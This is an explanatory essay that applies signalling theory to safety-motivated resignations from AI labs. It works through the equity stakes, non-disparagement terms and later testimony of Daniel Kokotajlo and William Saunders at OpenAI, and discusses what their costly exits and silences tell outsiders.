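# What a costly resignation from an AI lab tells an outsider

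## How an act that costs something can inform an outsider

Researchers at the labs that build the most advanced AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, sometimes resign and give safety as their reason. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that the company would act responsibly. Some who resign warn about AI as a whole, while others accuse their own lab of particular failings.

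A journalist, legislator or ordinary reader who hears such a warning usually cannot check it. The test results, internal messages and unreleased models stay inside the lab, and the lab has its own reasons to describe its conduct favourably. But an outsider can sometimes see that the person gave something up to leave. Signalling theory, from economics, describes when such an act carries information. Applying it to resignations first requires knowing what people give up by leaving.

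### What a leaver may give up

Labs pay their researchers a salary and equity (shares or share-like units in the company), and the equity is often the larger part. When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, its employees held around 1.8 billion stock options at an average price of $2.91, along with more than 1.1 billion other equity awards, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, so with shares on sale at $83, the average option was worth about $80. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) put staff holdings at $232 billion, an average of roughly $44 million for each of 5,300 employees. Holdings varied widely, and at least 400 early hires held $100 million or more.

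But $44 million is not the price of resigning, because employees who leave ordinarily keep the equity that has vested, or become theirs under a schedule, and lose only the rest. Many schedules also have a vesting cliff, a date before which a new employee owns none of the grant. Carta's *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* describes a one-year cliff, under which the first 25% vests after a year. Suppose a researcher receives a $4 million grant that vests over four years with this cliff. Resigning after eleven months forfeits all of it, resigning after a year forfeits $3 million, and resigning after three years forfeits $1 million.

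Vesting rules differ between labs and change over time. The industry standard is a twelve-month cliff, but OpenAI cut its own to six months in April 2025 and told staff in December that it would abolish the cliff entirely, according to Nusca's *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (2025), which recounts a Wall Street Journal report. Labs were competing hard for staff, and OpenAI expected to spend $6 billion on stock-based pay that year. Fidji Simo, the company's applications chief, told employees that the change should encourage new recruits to take risks, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). The change also lowers the financial cost of resigning early, because a recruit who quits after five months can leave with some equity instead of none.

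Employees who own shares also can't always sell them. Before Anthropic's listing there was no public market for its Class A shares, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Staff of a private company mostly depend on tender offers, which are arranged sales where they can turn shares into cash. In February 2026 Anthropic was planning one at a valuation of at least $350 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). Outside investors would buy the shares, and current and former employees with at least a year at the company could sell, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation*. On those terms, someone who left after a year lost nothing on vested shares. A company that excluded former staff from its tender offers would impose a second loss on people who left,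 on shares they already owned. Even a listing does not let employees sell everything at once. Fore reports that Anthropic's non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day and another 35% after the company's 2026 earnings.

Money is the easiest cost to count. Three others have no market price:

- Freedom to speak. A confidentiality agreement is a promise not to reveal the company's private information, which leaves criticism allowed. A non-disparagement agreement goes further and forbids criticism of the company, even criticism that rests on true or public information.
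- Access. Someone who leaves can no longer study unreleased models, read internal plans or argue with the people who make the decisions. For a safety researcher this may be most of the reason for having taken the job.
- Career. Other labs may hesitate to hire a person who has publicly criticised an employer, and there are few employers in the field.

Any gains from leaving, such as a rival's signing package, a book contract or relief from work that had become hard to bear, offset these losses.

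### Spence's model

The economist Michael Spence developed the theory for job applicants in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). An employer cannot observe how productive applicants are before hiring them, but can observe their education. Spence assumes, for the sake of argument, that education does not make anyone more productive, and asks whether an employer can still learn something from it.

Suppose half the applicants have a productivity of 1 and half have a productivity of 2. An amount *y* of education costs the less productive group *y* and the more productive group *y*/2, counting effort as well as money. The employer believes that applicants with at least a threshold amount, *y*\*, have productivity 2 and that the rest have productivity 1, and pays them accordingly. Education that falls short of the threshold or goes past it adds cost without raising pay, so each applicant chooses either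 no education or exactly *y*\*.

The less productive applicants skip the education if 1 > 2 − *y*\*, that is, if *y*\* is above 1. The more productive ones acquire it if 2 − *y*\*/2 > 1, that is, if *y*\* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore produces what economists call a separating outcome, in which the two groups behave differently and the employer can tell from the diploma which group an applicant belongs to. In a pooling outcome, both groups behave alike and the employer learns nothing. This happens, for instance, if the threshold is low and the employer believes that people who reach it are an ordinary mixture of the two groups, worth 1.5 on average, while people who do not are worth 1.

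| Outcome | Applicant's productivity | Pay without education | Pay with education, minus its cost | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separating, *y*\* = 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | No education |
| Separating, *y*\* = 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 | Education |
| Pooling, *y*\* = 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1 | Education |
| Pooling, *y*\* = 0.4 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3 | Education |

In the pooling rows, everyone acquires a credential that distinguishes nobody. Spence also describes the opposite case, in which nobody acquires education. If the employer pays uneducated applicants the average of 1.5, even the more productive applicants do better without education than by meeting an education threshold of 1.5.

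In the model, the employer can learn from an applicant's education because it costs one group more than the other. A higher cost does not by itself make education more informative. Raising the threshold from 1.1 to 1.9 makes education much more expensive but sorts the applicants no better. If education cost both groups the same, it could never be informative in equilibrium, however much it cost.

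The same reasoning applies to resignations, with researchers in place of applicants and belief in place of productivity. Suppose two researchers at the same lab each have $3 million in unvested equity. One thinks the lab is behaving recklessly and would give up $4 million to leave. The other is content. If neither has a better job to go to, only the worried researcher leaves, and an observer who knows the terms can infer the worry. If a rival offers each of them $3.5 million to move, both leave and forfeit $3 million, so the forfeit no longer distinguishes them. An outsider who reads only that a researcher "walked away from $3 million" cannot tell whether a rival covered the loss.

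A resignation can inform people the researcher never had in mind, even if the researcher isn't trying to communicate anything. Spence points out that a student acquiring an education "need not think of himself as signaling", and the same is true of a researcher who quits quietly because the work has become intolerable.

Resignation is a less precise signal than education, though, because an employee can't partly resign. Spence shows that signalling can fail when the signal is available only in widely spaced amounts, because one amount may be too small to distinguish the groups and the next too costly for anyone to choose. If leaving a lab costs more than even its most worried employees will bear, everyone stays, and an outsider learns little from the absence of resignations.

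Outsiders have less chance to correct their mistakes than the employer in Spence's hiring model. That employer hires people repeatedly, finds out how productive they are and corrects mistaken beliefs about what education indicates. Outsiders see few resignations from AI labs and often never learn whether the leaver's account was accurate, so they may misread resignations for years.

### Cheap talk and the likelihood ratio

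Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making, whether it is true or false. A lab's announcement that it takes safety seriously is close to a pure example, since a careful lab and a careless one would both publish it. Cheap talk can still inform a listener when speaker and listener want the same thing. A stranger giving directions, for example, normally has no reason to lie. But it is weak evidence when the speaker would want the audience to believe the statement even if it were false.

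A person who resigns may lose millions by leaving, but once they are out, they may lose nothing more by adding another accusation to their public letter. Making an accusation carries its own risk when a non-disparagement agreement puts money at stake or a false claim would be easy to expose.

Bayes' rule gives a way to express how much any of this should move an observer. A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. It can be restated as odds: a credence of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is then

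new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Suppose an outsider has a credence of 20% that a lab skipped a safety test it had promised to run, and the lab then delays its safety report. The outsider thinks such a delay has a probability of 60% if the lab skipped the test and 20% if it did not, since reports run late for ordinary reasons. The likelihood ratio is 3, the odds move from 1 to 4 to 3 to 4, and the credence rises to about 43%.

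Spence's pooling and separating outcomes are the two ends of this scale. In a pooling outcome, people are equally likely to perform the act whether or not they hold the belief, so the ratio is 1 and the observer's credence should not change. In a perfectly separating outcome, people without the belief never perform the act, so the ratio is infinite and a single observation establishes that the person holds the belief. Real resignations fall somewhere in between. A high net cost (what the leaver gives up minus what they gain) raises the ratio by making resignation unlikely for anyone without the belief.

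### Three questions in one signal

A likelihood ratio always applies to a particular claim, but people who call a resignation "a signal" tend not to say which claim they mean. It could be evidence about at least three things: whether the person leaving is sincere, whether they are right, and whether their belief concerns this lab's conduct or AI in general.

When someone gives up a lot to make a warning, the sacrifice is most directly evidence that they believe it. Someone who didn't believe the warning would have little reason to make that sacrifice, unless fame, settling a grudge or a better job made up for the loss.

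A costly resignation can be evidence that the leaver has a strong conviction without being evidence that the conviction is true. Spence notes that the same characteristic can be a signal for some jobs and not for others, because its cost may fall with one ability and be unrelated to another. Similarly, resigning is easier to bear for someone with a strong conviction, whether or not that conviction is true.

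The cost of a resignation is some indirect evidence that the leaver's claims are accurate. Lab employees have a large financial interest in believing that all is well, so a person who concludes the opposite has reasoned against that interest and has probably checked the facts before giving up a fortune. But the people who leave tend to be the most alarmed members of staff, and these will include some who have overestimated the danger. If one in a thousand of Anthropic's 5,300 employees were badly mistaken and felt strongly enough to quit, there would be about five sincere, costly resignations based on a mistake. To judge accuracy, an outsider does better to ask what the leaver was in a position to see and whether documents or colleagues support the account.

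Outsiders can easily overlook the difference between an internal problem at a lab and a danger in the technology itself or in the race among labs to build it. An internal problem is a fact about one lab's own conduct, such as a broken commitment or a skipped test. A researcher who comes to think that nobody should build such systems would leave even a lab that had kept every promise, and would leave its competitors for the same reason. That resignation can be sincere, and even correct, but it is about as probable at a well-run lab as at a badly run one, so its likelihood ratio for the claim that this lab has an internal problem is close to 1.

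A leaver's own words can mislead an outsider about whether the resignation reflects a belief about AI in general or about the lab. A researcher with general fears about AI may have tolerated the job for years and quit only when the lab broke a commitment. A leaver bound by a non-disparagement agreement may speak of the technology's dangers because the agreement forbids complaints about the company.

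## Daniel Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit agreement, 2024

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, according to TIME. Governance researchers study how companies and governments should make decisions about AI. He resigned in April 2024. Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo* quotes the reason he gave on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers: "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is the industry's term for a computer program that can do anything a human can.

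That reason is a prediction about OpenAI in particular. Kokotajlo did not allege a broken commitment or a skipped test, so the statement does not by itself describe an internal problem. Rothman, who later spoke to him for The New Yorker, reported that he had become convinced OpenAI wasn't prepared for what it was building. Kokotajlo also told Rothman that alignment, the techniques for making AI follow human commands and values, was lagging behind gains in intelligence. That would be a problem for OpenAI's competitors too.

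His remarks about management come closer to describing an internal problem. In June 2024 he told the New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to reach AGI first (quoted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*). In October 2026 he told New York Magazine that the company's leaders were good at hearing people out, agreeing with them and then doing nothing, according to a summary of the interview in the Chinese newsletter 不懂经 (2026), *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* ("Why are top AI researchers starting to defect from their own companies?"). An outsider would need details to check either remark, and Kokotajlo may not have been free to give them, because he had signed a confidentiality agreement when he joined.

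### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

When Kokotajlo left, OpenAI was giving departing employees a further agreement to sign. The Vox journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) made its terms public on 17 May 2024 in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*. Its non-disparagement clause had no end date, so anyone who signed could not criticise OpenAI for the rest of their life. A secrecy clause also forbade them to acknowledge that the agreement existed. An outsider therefore could not tell whether a former employee was silent because they were content or because they had signed.

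OpenAI enforced these clauses by threatening departing employees' vested equity. An employee who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all of it. Departing employees expect to lose unvested equity, but they tend to think of vested equity as pay they have already earned.

Vox published the documents themselves on 22 May, along with more detail on how the company used them. A separation letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release of claims, a promise not to sue, if they wanted to keep their vested units. In return for signing the non-disparagement agreement, employees got only the equity they had already earned. Companies more commonly offer extra severance pay for signing such papers, so people who refuse lose only the extra pay.

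Some leavers had much less than 60 days. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the termination papers expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week to review them, and a company representative replied that the agreement had to be signed within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity". Most of the former employees signed. With only a week to decide and find a lawyer, they may not have worked out how much they valued their freedom to criticise. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence that they had no criticisms.

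One former employee declined the first agreement and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead told him that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. OpenAI was a private company, then worth about $80 billion, so a person barred from all tender offers would still own shares worth millions on paper but might wait years for a chance to sell them.

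OpenAI's authority for both threats came from the incorporation documents of the holding company that managed OpenAI employees' equity. Under these documents, a departing employee who did not sign a release within 60 days lost their vested equity. The documents also let the company, at its "sole and absolute discretion", reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero and choose who could sell in a tender offer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had signed the documents on 10 April 2023.

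The exit agreement was itself an internal problem, because OpenAI had promised openness and accountability but was using its employees' savings to stop them criticising it. But the evidence for this is the signed and dated paperwork, which would be just as strong if Kokotajlo had been risking only a few hundred dollars.

### What Kokotajlo stood to lose

Kokotajlo refused to sign. On LessWrong, a user called simeon_c started a discussion suggesting that funders of AI safety work might reward him for refusing. Kokotajlo replied there that the equity he gave up was hard to value but probably made up at least 85% of his family's net worth, counting the equity itself. By that estimate, it was worth more than five times everything else the family owned. TIME puts the equity at about $2 million, which would make the rest of the family's wealth roughly $350,000.

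The percentage matters more than the dollar figure. Economists often assume that each halving of a person's wealth hurts about as much as the one before. On that assumption, Kokotajlo's loss, equivalent to falling from $100 to $15, would be about 2.7 halvings. Someone with $20 million who gave up the same $2 million would lose a tenth of their wealth, or about 0.15 of a halving. Kokotajlo's loss would be around eighteen times as severe, although a headline about either person would give the same dollar figure.

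OpenAI had tied the equity to the exit agreement, though some readers doubted at first that Kokotajlo meant vested equity. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion thought he probably meant unvested equity, or equity that the company took back from everyone who quit. He would have lost either by leaving, whether or not he signed, and the usual penalty for not signing was the loss of a much smaller severance payment. In that case, resigning would have cost him the 85%, and refusing to sign would have cost him little. The commenter later corrected this and called OpenAI's terms "unusually brutal".

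The word "vested" was still somewhat misleading, because equity that had vested under the ordinary schedule was hardly the employee's own if the company could cancel it or block its sale. A court might not have let OpenAI cancel it. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", and one LessWrong commenter expected the threat to fail in court. A departing employee who also expected it to fail would have had less reason to fear losing the shares outright, but would still have faced a legal fight with a far richer opponent and possible exclusion from tender offers.

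### Altman's reply and the equity Kokotajlo kept

After Piper's first article appeared, an OpenAI spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told her they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked the spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

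On 18 May, Altman publicly acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He apologised and said that OpenAI had never used it. "Vested equity is vested equity, full stop," he wrote. He added that he had not known about the provision and should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision had been in place since 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

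Vox's documents cast doubt on the executives' accounts of how little they knew. Kwon had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition, and Altman had signed the incorporation documents. OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses could have got into those documents without Altman's knowledge. Altman's signature shows that he had the chance to read the terms, but not that he did. In April 2025 Todor Markov, a former employee, disputed Altman's account in a court declaration connected with Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Fortune (2025).

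Altman's claim that OpenAI never took back any vested equity may well be true, but it doesn't show that the threat was harmless. A company has no need to cancel the equity of people who sign and stay silent, and most departing employees signed. The claim would also be true even if OpenAI had barred someone from tender offers, because that person would still have owned the shares.

OpenAI changed its policy in two steps. Altman first said that former employees who were worried about an old agreement they had signed could contact him. A LessWrong commenter noticed that this offer left out Kokotajlo, who hadn't signed. On 22 May OpenAI said it would never take away vested equity, even from people who had not signed, and would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It would also release former employees from the clauses they had already signed, except where the company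 had also agreed not to criticise the former employee. It gave a weaker assurance about tender offers, saying that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price as everyone else and that it didn't expect this to change.

Kokotajlo kept his equity in the end. According to 不懂经, New York Magazine specifically noted this in its October 2026 article. 不懂经 concluded that there was no need to portray the people who leave as saints who gave up all their wealth.

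That is a fair correction to the story that Kokotajlo lost a fortune, but it does not make his refusal less informative. As with education in Spence's model, what counts is the cost a person expects when making the decision. For Kokotajlo, the relevant figure is the expected loss:

expected loss = probability that OpenAI carries out the threat × value of the equity.

If Kokotajlo thought he had a 90% chance of losing $2 million, his expected loss was $1.8 million. If he thought the company was bluffing and put the chance at 5%, it was $100,000. He ended up losing nothing, so an outsider can't infer from the outcome how much he expected to lose. An outsider who judges by outcomes could also overestimate what a leaver was willing to give up. Someone who felt sure that OpenAI would back down, and then lost everything, would have made a large sacrifice without intending to.

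Kokotajlo's own estimate was probably high. He wrote about "the equity I gave up" as though it were already gone, and Piper reported on 17 May that he had confirmed having to surrender it. He had little reason to think the threat was a bluff. OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's equity, which might have reassured him, but this was hard to discover because the secrecy clause barred former employees who had signed from discussing the agreement.

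An outsider should look at when a critic of OpenAI decided to speak. Before 22 May 2024, a former employee who criticised the company risked their vested equity, whether they had refused to sign the exit agreement or had signed it and were breaking it. Afterwards, anyone who believed the company's promise risked much less. The promise seems to have held for at least one critic. Jacob Coxon, who warned publicly in September 2026 about the companies building AI, still owned OpenAI equity at the time, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Later critics may be just as sincere as Kokotajlo, but their criticism doesn't provide the same financial evidence of sincerity.

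### The price of leaving and the price of speaking

Accounts of the case often run together two decisions that Kokotajlo made: to resign, and to refuse the agreement. They had different prices.

| Choice | Vested equity | Unvested equity and future pay | Freedom to criticise OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | Keeps it | Keeps earning | Limited by the job |
| Leave and sign | Keeps it | Loses it | Gives it up for life |
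| Leave and refuse | Risks all of it | Loses it | Keeps it, but still can't reveal confidential information |

By leaving, Kokotajlo lost his salary, any unvested equity and his position inside the company, where he had tried to change its direction. These losses are the difference between the first two rows, and he has not published a figure for them. The difference between the last two rows is what he stood to lose by keeping his freedom to speak. The 85% belongs here because he could have resigned over safety, signed the exit agreement and kept every vested share.

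So the $2 million is evidence of how much he valued being free to criticise OpenAI afterwards, not of how badly he wanted to leave. He gave that as his reason in the LessWrong discussion, adding that he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say and was "a bit scared of media attention". These remarks make it less likely that he refused to sign in order to become famous or to expose a particular scandal. His existing confidentiality agreement would have been an obstacle to exposing one anyway.

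Kokotajlo gave up money for something like an option, a right to criticise OpenAI that he might or might not use. Suppose a departing employee sees a one in four chance that they will ever want to criticise the company, and expects to lose $2 million by refusing to sign. Refusing makes sense only if being able to speak when the time comes is worth at least $8 million to them, counting any good it does for other people. Someone who trusted OpenAI completely would put the chance near zero and would probably sign. The refusal is therefore some evidence that Kokotajlo seriously distrusted the company, which fits the reason he gave for resigning. Whether OpenAI deserved the distrust depends on what he had seen there.

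He might also have refused for reasons that had little to do with OpenAI's conduct. Some people would object on principle to a lifelong ban on criticising anyone. There was also a professional reason to refuse. One LessWrong commenter argued that signing such an agreement with a major AI company should disqualify a person from leadership roles in AI safety, particularly in policy, and that Kokotajlo had a decent chance of holding one. If he agreed, refusing put his savings at risk but protected his career, so he sacrificed less on balance than the 85% figure suggests.

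Another commenter, who had signed confidentiality agreements with OpenAI about three times, objected that these were routine and left people free to discuss whatever they learned elsewhere. But the commenter considered non-disparagement agreements much worse, and thought signing a secret one should disqualify people from jobs where others might take their silence about a company as approval. On that view, too, a governance researcher had something to gain by refusing to sign.

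Kokotajlo did not know whether the sacrifice had been worth it. One participant in the discussion asked whether his freedom to speak was worth more than the good that $2 million in donations could have done, if he would otherwise have given the money away. The commenter who was thinking of leadership roles said yes, because few people could do that work and a restriction on his speech would have kept him from it. The question became less pressing once he had both the money and the freedom, but he had to decide before he knew he would get both.

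Kokotajlo's uncertainty about whether the price had been too high suggests that OpenAI's terms came fairly close to the most he was willing to pay. Someone willing to give up ten times as much would be unlikely to wonder about that. It also suggests that a colleague who was slightly less worried, or slightly less able to afford the loss, would have signed. William Saunders and others who said less when they left may have shared many of his concerns.

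That possibility was part of the case for compensating people who refuse. Simeon_c thought that repaying everything Kokotajlo had lost might be too much for funders, but that a smaller payment would encourage others to turn down such agreements. Another commenter preferred to fund a legal challenge, which might remove the threat for everyone without enriching OpenAI. Either plan would make a refusal less informative, because refusing would carry less risk. The public would probably still gain, since it would hear from more former employees and could judge what they said. Kokotajlo had already refused when simeon_c made the proposal, so the proposal doesn't weaken the evidence from his decision.

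## William Saunders and the silence of OpenAI's leavers

William Saunders signed the agreement that Kokotajlo refused. He had spent three years at OpenAI, most recently on its Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. He resigned on 15 February 2024 but announced it only in early May, in a short post on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum under the username William_S. The post described his research and gave the date of his resignation, but did not say why he had resigned.

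One reader asked William_S why he had resigned and why he was announcing it now. Another asked why he had posted, and he answered, "No comment." He was responding to the question about the post, though some later accounts present this as his reply about why he quit.

### What readers inferred

Some readers guessed correctly that Saunders had signed an exit agreement. One LessWrong commenter argued that so many former employees had gone quiet when asked about such agreements that there must be one they could not mention, probably tied to their equity. Piper's article confirmed this within weeks, and in June Saunders told TIME that he had signed to keep the right to sell his equity. He had seven days to decide and was discouraged from speaking to a lawyer first, according to Business Insider's *He quit OpenAI, branding it reckless* (2024).

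Readers had more trouble working out why he had left. One suspected many subtle problems rather than a single scandal. Another thought ordinary office politics might explain everything. Someone objected that if all were well, the leavers would have said so, since a few reassuring words would have helped OpenAI and calmed many people. Yet another argued that employees would have spoken up if they had seen signs of AGI arriving within a year, so they probably hadn't seen any.

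Gizmodo looked for clues in the letter that more than 700 OpenAI employees signed in support of Altman after the board fired him in November 2023. Saunders's name was missing from the copy Gizmodo examined. His absence stands out because nearly everyone signed, but he may have signed a later version.

### When silence gives a speaker away

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers in 1981 that silence can reveal bad news. Suppose used cars are worth $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 or $5,000, in equal numbers. Each seller knows what their car is worth and can prove it with a free certificate.

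1. If buyers assume that a car without a certificate is average, they offer $3,000 for it. Sellers of $4,000 and $5,000 cars can do better by showing their certificates.
2. Buyers realise that the remaining cars are worth $3,000 at most, or $2,000 on average, and lower their offer to $2,000. Sellers of $3,000 cars now show their certificates too.
3. The offer falls to $1,500, and sellers of $2,000 cars show theirs.
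4. Only the sellers of $1,000 cars have nothing to gain by speaking, and buyers know what their silence means.

Economists call this unravelling. It happens only if proof is free, nobody can fake it, and buyers know the seller has the information. If certificates cost $1,200 each, the unravelling stops when the offer reaches $2,000. Sellers of $3,000 cars would keep only $1,800 after paying for a certificate, so they stay silent, and buyers can no longer tell their cars from the worst ones.

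Both LessWrong readers reasoned this way. One thought silence was a bad sign because contented leavers would want to speak, and the other thought it was a good sign because alarmed leavers would. But silence is evidence against a view only if people who held it would have been both eager and able to say so, and neither group was. Alarmed leavers risked their equity by speaking. Contented leavers could praise OpenAI freely, but few people bother to announce that a former employer was fine, and praise from someone with millions at stake would not have proved much.

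Suppose that 30 of 100 leavers have a serious criticism and the other 70 are content and say nothing. If critics risk nothing by speaking and 20 of them do, 10 of the 80 silent leavers are critics. An outsider's credence that a silent leaver has a serious criticism should then fall from 30% to 12.5%. If speaking could cost them their savings and only one critic does, 29 of the 99 silent leavers are critics, and the credence should fall only to about 29%. Saunders's silence in early May was close to the second case, so although it was good evidence that he had signed an agreement, it was poor evidence about OpenAI's conduct.

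### What Saunders had left out

OpenAI began releasing former employees from their non-disparagement agreements on 23 May. Saunders then spoke to several publications, though he did not think doing so was safe. OpenAI had told him it did not intend to enforce his agreement, but he told TIME that he might never get access to vested equity worth millions of dollars because he gave the interview. He also told Business Insider that the company had not made clear whether it would let its critics sell their shares.

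Saunders's case differs from Kokotajlo's in timing. In February he gave up his freedom to criticise and kept his equity. In June he put some of that equity at risk, when public attention had made it much harder for OpenAI to punish him. His expected loss was probably smaller than Kokotajlo's but not zero, so his interviews are still some evidence that he meant what he said.

Saunders's criticisms were general at first. He told Business Insider that OpenAI had not adequately addressed concerns he raised while working there. In July he said on a podcast that he had resigned because he did not want to work for the "Titanic of AI" (quoted in Tangermann, *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*).

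He was more specific in September, in his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024). He testified that for long periods OpenAI had vulnerabilities that would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass its access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He also said that OpenAI had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigorous testing, and that the leaders of the Superalignment team had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

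The security failing is an internal problem in the strict sense, and an investigator with access to OpenAI's records could confirm or refute it. Saunders was in a position to know about it because he was one of the engineers who could have got past the controls. His former teammate Leopold Aschenbrenner gives his claim some support. Aschenbrenner had shared a memo with the company's directors about its security, which he has since described as "egregiously insufficient". He says his dismissal was partly related to telling the board that he had been warned for sharing the memo. OpenAI told employees that it had fired him for sharing a document with outside researchers.

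In other parts of the testimony, Saunders spoke about AI in general. He said that nobody knows how to ensure that AGI will be safe, that it might arrive in as little as three years, and that the whole industry has an incentive to develop quickly. But he said he resigned because he had lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI by itself.

He had known about the vulnerabilities since before February, so anyone who concluded in early May that he had nothing specific to report would have been wrong.

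### Did criticism rise when its price fell?

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that OpenAI confirmed it was releasing a majority of past employees from non-disparagement agreements. The release offers a rough natural test, because criticism should have increased afterwards if the agreements had been holding it back.

Twelve days later, on 4 June, thirteen current and former lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven gave their names and six were anonymous.

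| Employer | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, current | 0 | 4 |
| OpenAI, former | 5 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind, current | 1 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind, former | 1 | 0 |

At OpenAI, the signatories who risked more by speaking were less likely to give their names. All four current employees, who still had a job to lose, withheld theirs, while five of the seven former employees signed by name. But Neel Nanda also signed by name while working at Google DeepMind, and thirteen people are too few for a strong conclusion.

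The letter's signatories asked AI companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to prevent criticism about risk, to support open criticism, and to set up an anonymous way of reporting concerns to boards, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed. They said confidentiality agreements still kept them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower protection covers illegal activity, they said, but no law yet regulated many of the risks that worried them.

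Platformer criticised the signatories for offering few details. Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, objected that safety work depends on colleagues keeping each other's confidences, and called the letter "a massive crack in that foundation". The lack of detail makes the letter weak evidence of any particular internal problem, but it is better evidence that several people who knew the labs well thought the existing ways of raising concerns were inadequate.

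Most former employees stayed quiet. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post from around the same time, estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the agreements, and found only five who had publicly reported being released. It invited others to come forward, so that the silence of anyone still bound would stand out more. This attempt to start the unravelling that Grossman and Milgrom describe made little progress. The post suggested that OpenAI might not have sent release emails to everyone.

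Piper replied that she was confident OpenAI had released nearly everyone. About half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the release later told her they were free, as did many others. She had heard from nobody who had asked to be released and been refused. If she was right, most of the people who stayed silent were already free, and readers were wrong to take their silence as a sign that they were still bound.

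Former employees in the discussion gave several reasons for continued silence:

- One had a release email that covered the non-disparagement clause but not the secrecy clause, and so felt unable to mention having been released until OpenAI gave permission.
- Jacob Hilton, who also signed the June letter, said that most people do not want to be associated with a controversy and are not inclined to disparage a former employer. He added that OpenAI might still have other ways to retaliate.
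- A researcher who had moved to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had never worried about losing money. Confidentiality agreements mattered more, because they cover anything a person observed inside a lab. So did the labs' informal power to withhold cooperation or make life harder for a critic's colleagues.

The release therefore freed people only to criticise OpenAI using public information, and much of the later criticism was of that type. In August, Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote to a California senator that OpenAI's public objections to the AI safety bill SB 1047 did "not seem in good faith", as Goldman reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). Former employees later joined an open letter against OpenAI's plan to restructure, which was also public and, according to Fortune, would have ended nonprofit control over the development of AGI.

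Criticism rose after the release, but only a small fraction of those released took part. The release may not have caused all of the increase. Senior safety researchers had just resigned, and Vox's reporting had made OpenAI's treatment of its staff a national story, which would have encouraged critics to speak even if the agreements had stayed in force. OpenAI left no comparable group of former employees bound, so nobody can separate the effect of the release from the effects of these events.

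### Counting reports, and paying for silence

In "Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing" (2019), the economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel study what an authority can learn from unverifiable reports when the accused can threaten the people who make them. The number of reports is a poor guide to the amount of wrongdoing, because a well-behaved organisation and one that intimidates its staff effectively may both produce none. By the same reasoning, the rise in criticism of OpenAI after May 2024 is evidence that the agreements had suppressed some criticism, not that the company's conduct had got worse.

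Hiding the names of people who report is not enough to protect them. If a regulator investigates only when someone complains, an investigation reveals that someone did, and the company may be able to guess who. Chassang and Padró i Miquel propose making the regulator's response depend less closely on the reports. Suppose a regulator investigates 80% of labs that have been reported and 30% of those that have not. An investigation is then only about 2.7 times as likely at a lab that was reported as at one that was not. A manager who thought there was a 10% chance that somebody had reported the lab should raise that to about 23% after an investigation begins, which leaves an accused employee room to deny it.

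*Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (Richter and Kusner, 2026) shows that this protection reduces the information the regulator can use. The paper considers a regulator that sometimes picks a lab at random and otherwise investigates the lab with the most reports. With five labs, picking entirely at random would select the most-reported one 20% of the time. If the regulator guarantees that a lab's rate of detecting a report exceeds its false-alarm rate by no more than 10 percentage points, it can select the most-reported lab at most 30% of the time. Richter and Kusner propose adding random noise to a running count of reports instead. That method becomes accurate when one lab has many more reports than the others, but a single employee with a serious concern would still have little influence on which lab the regulator investigates.

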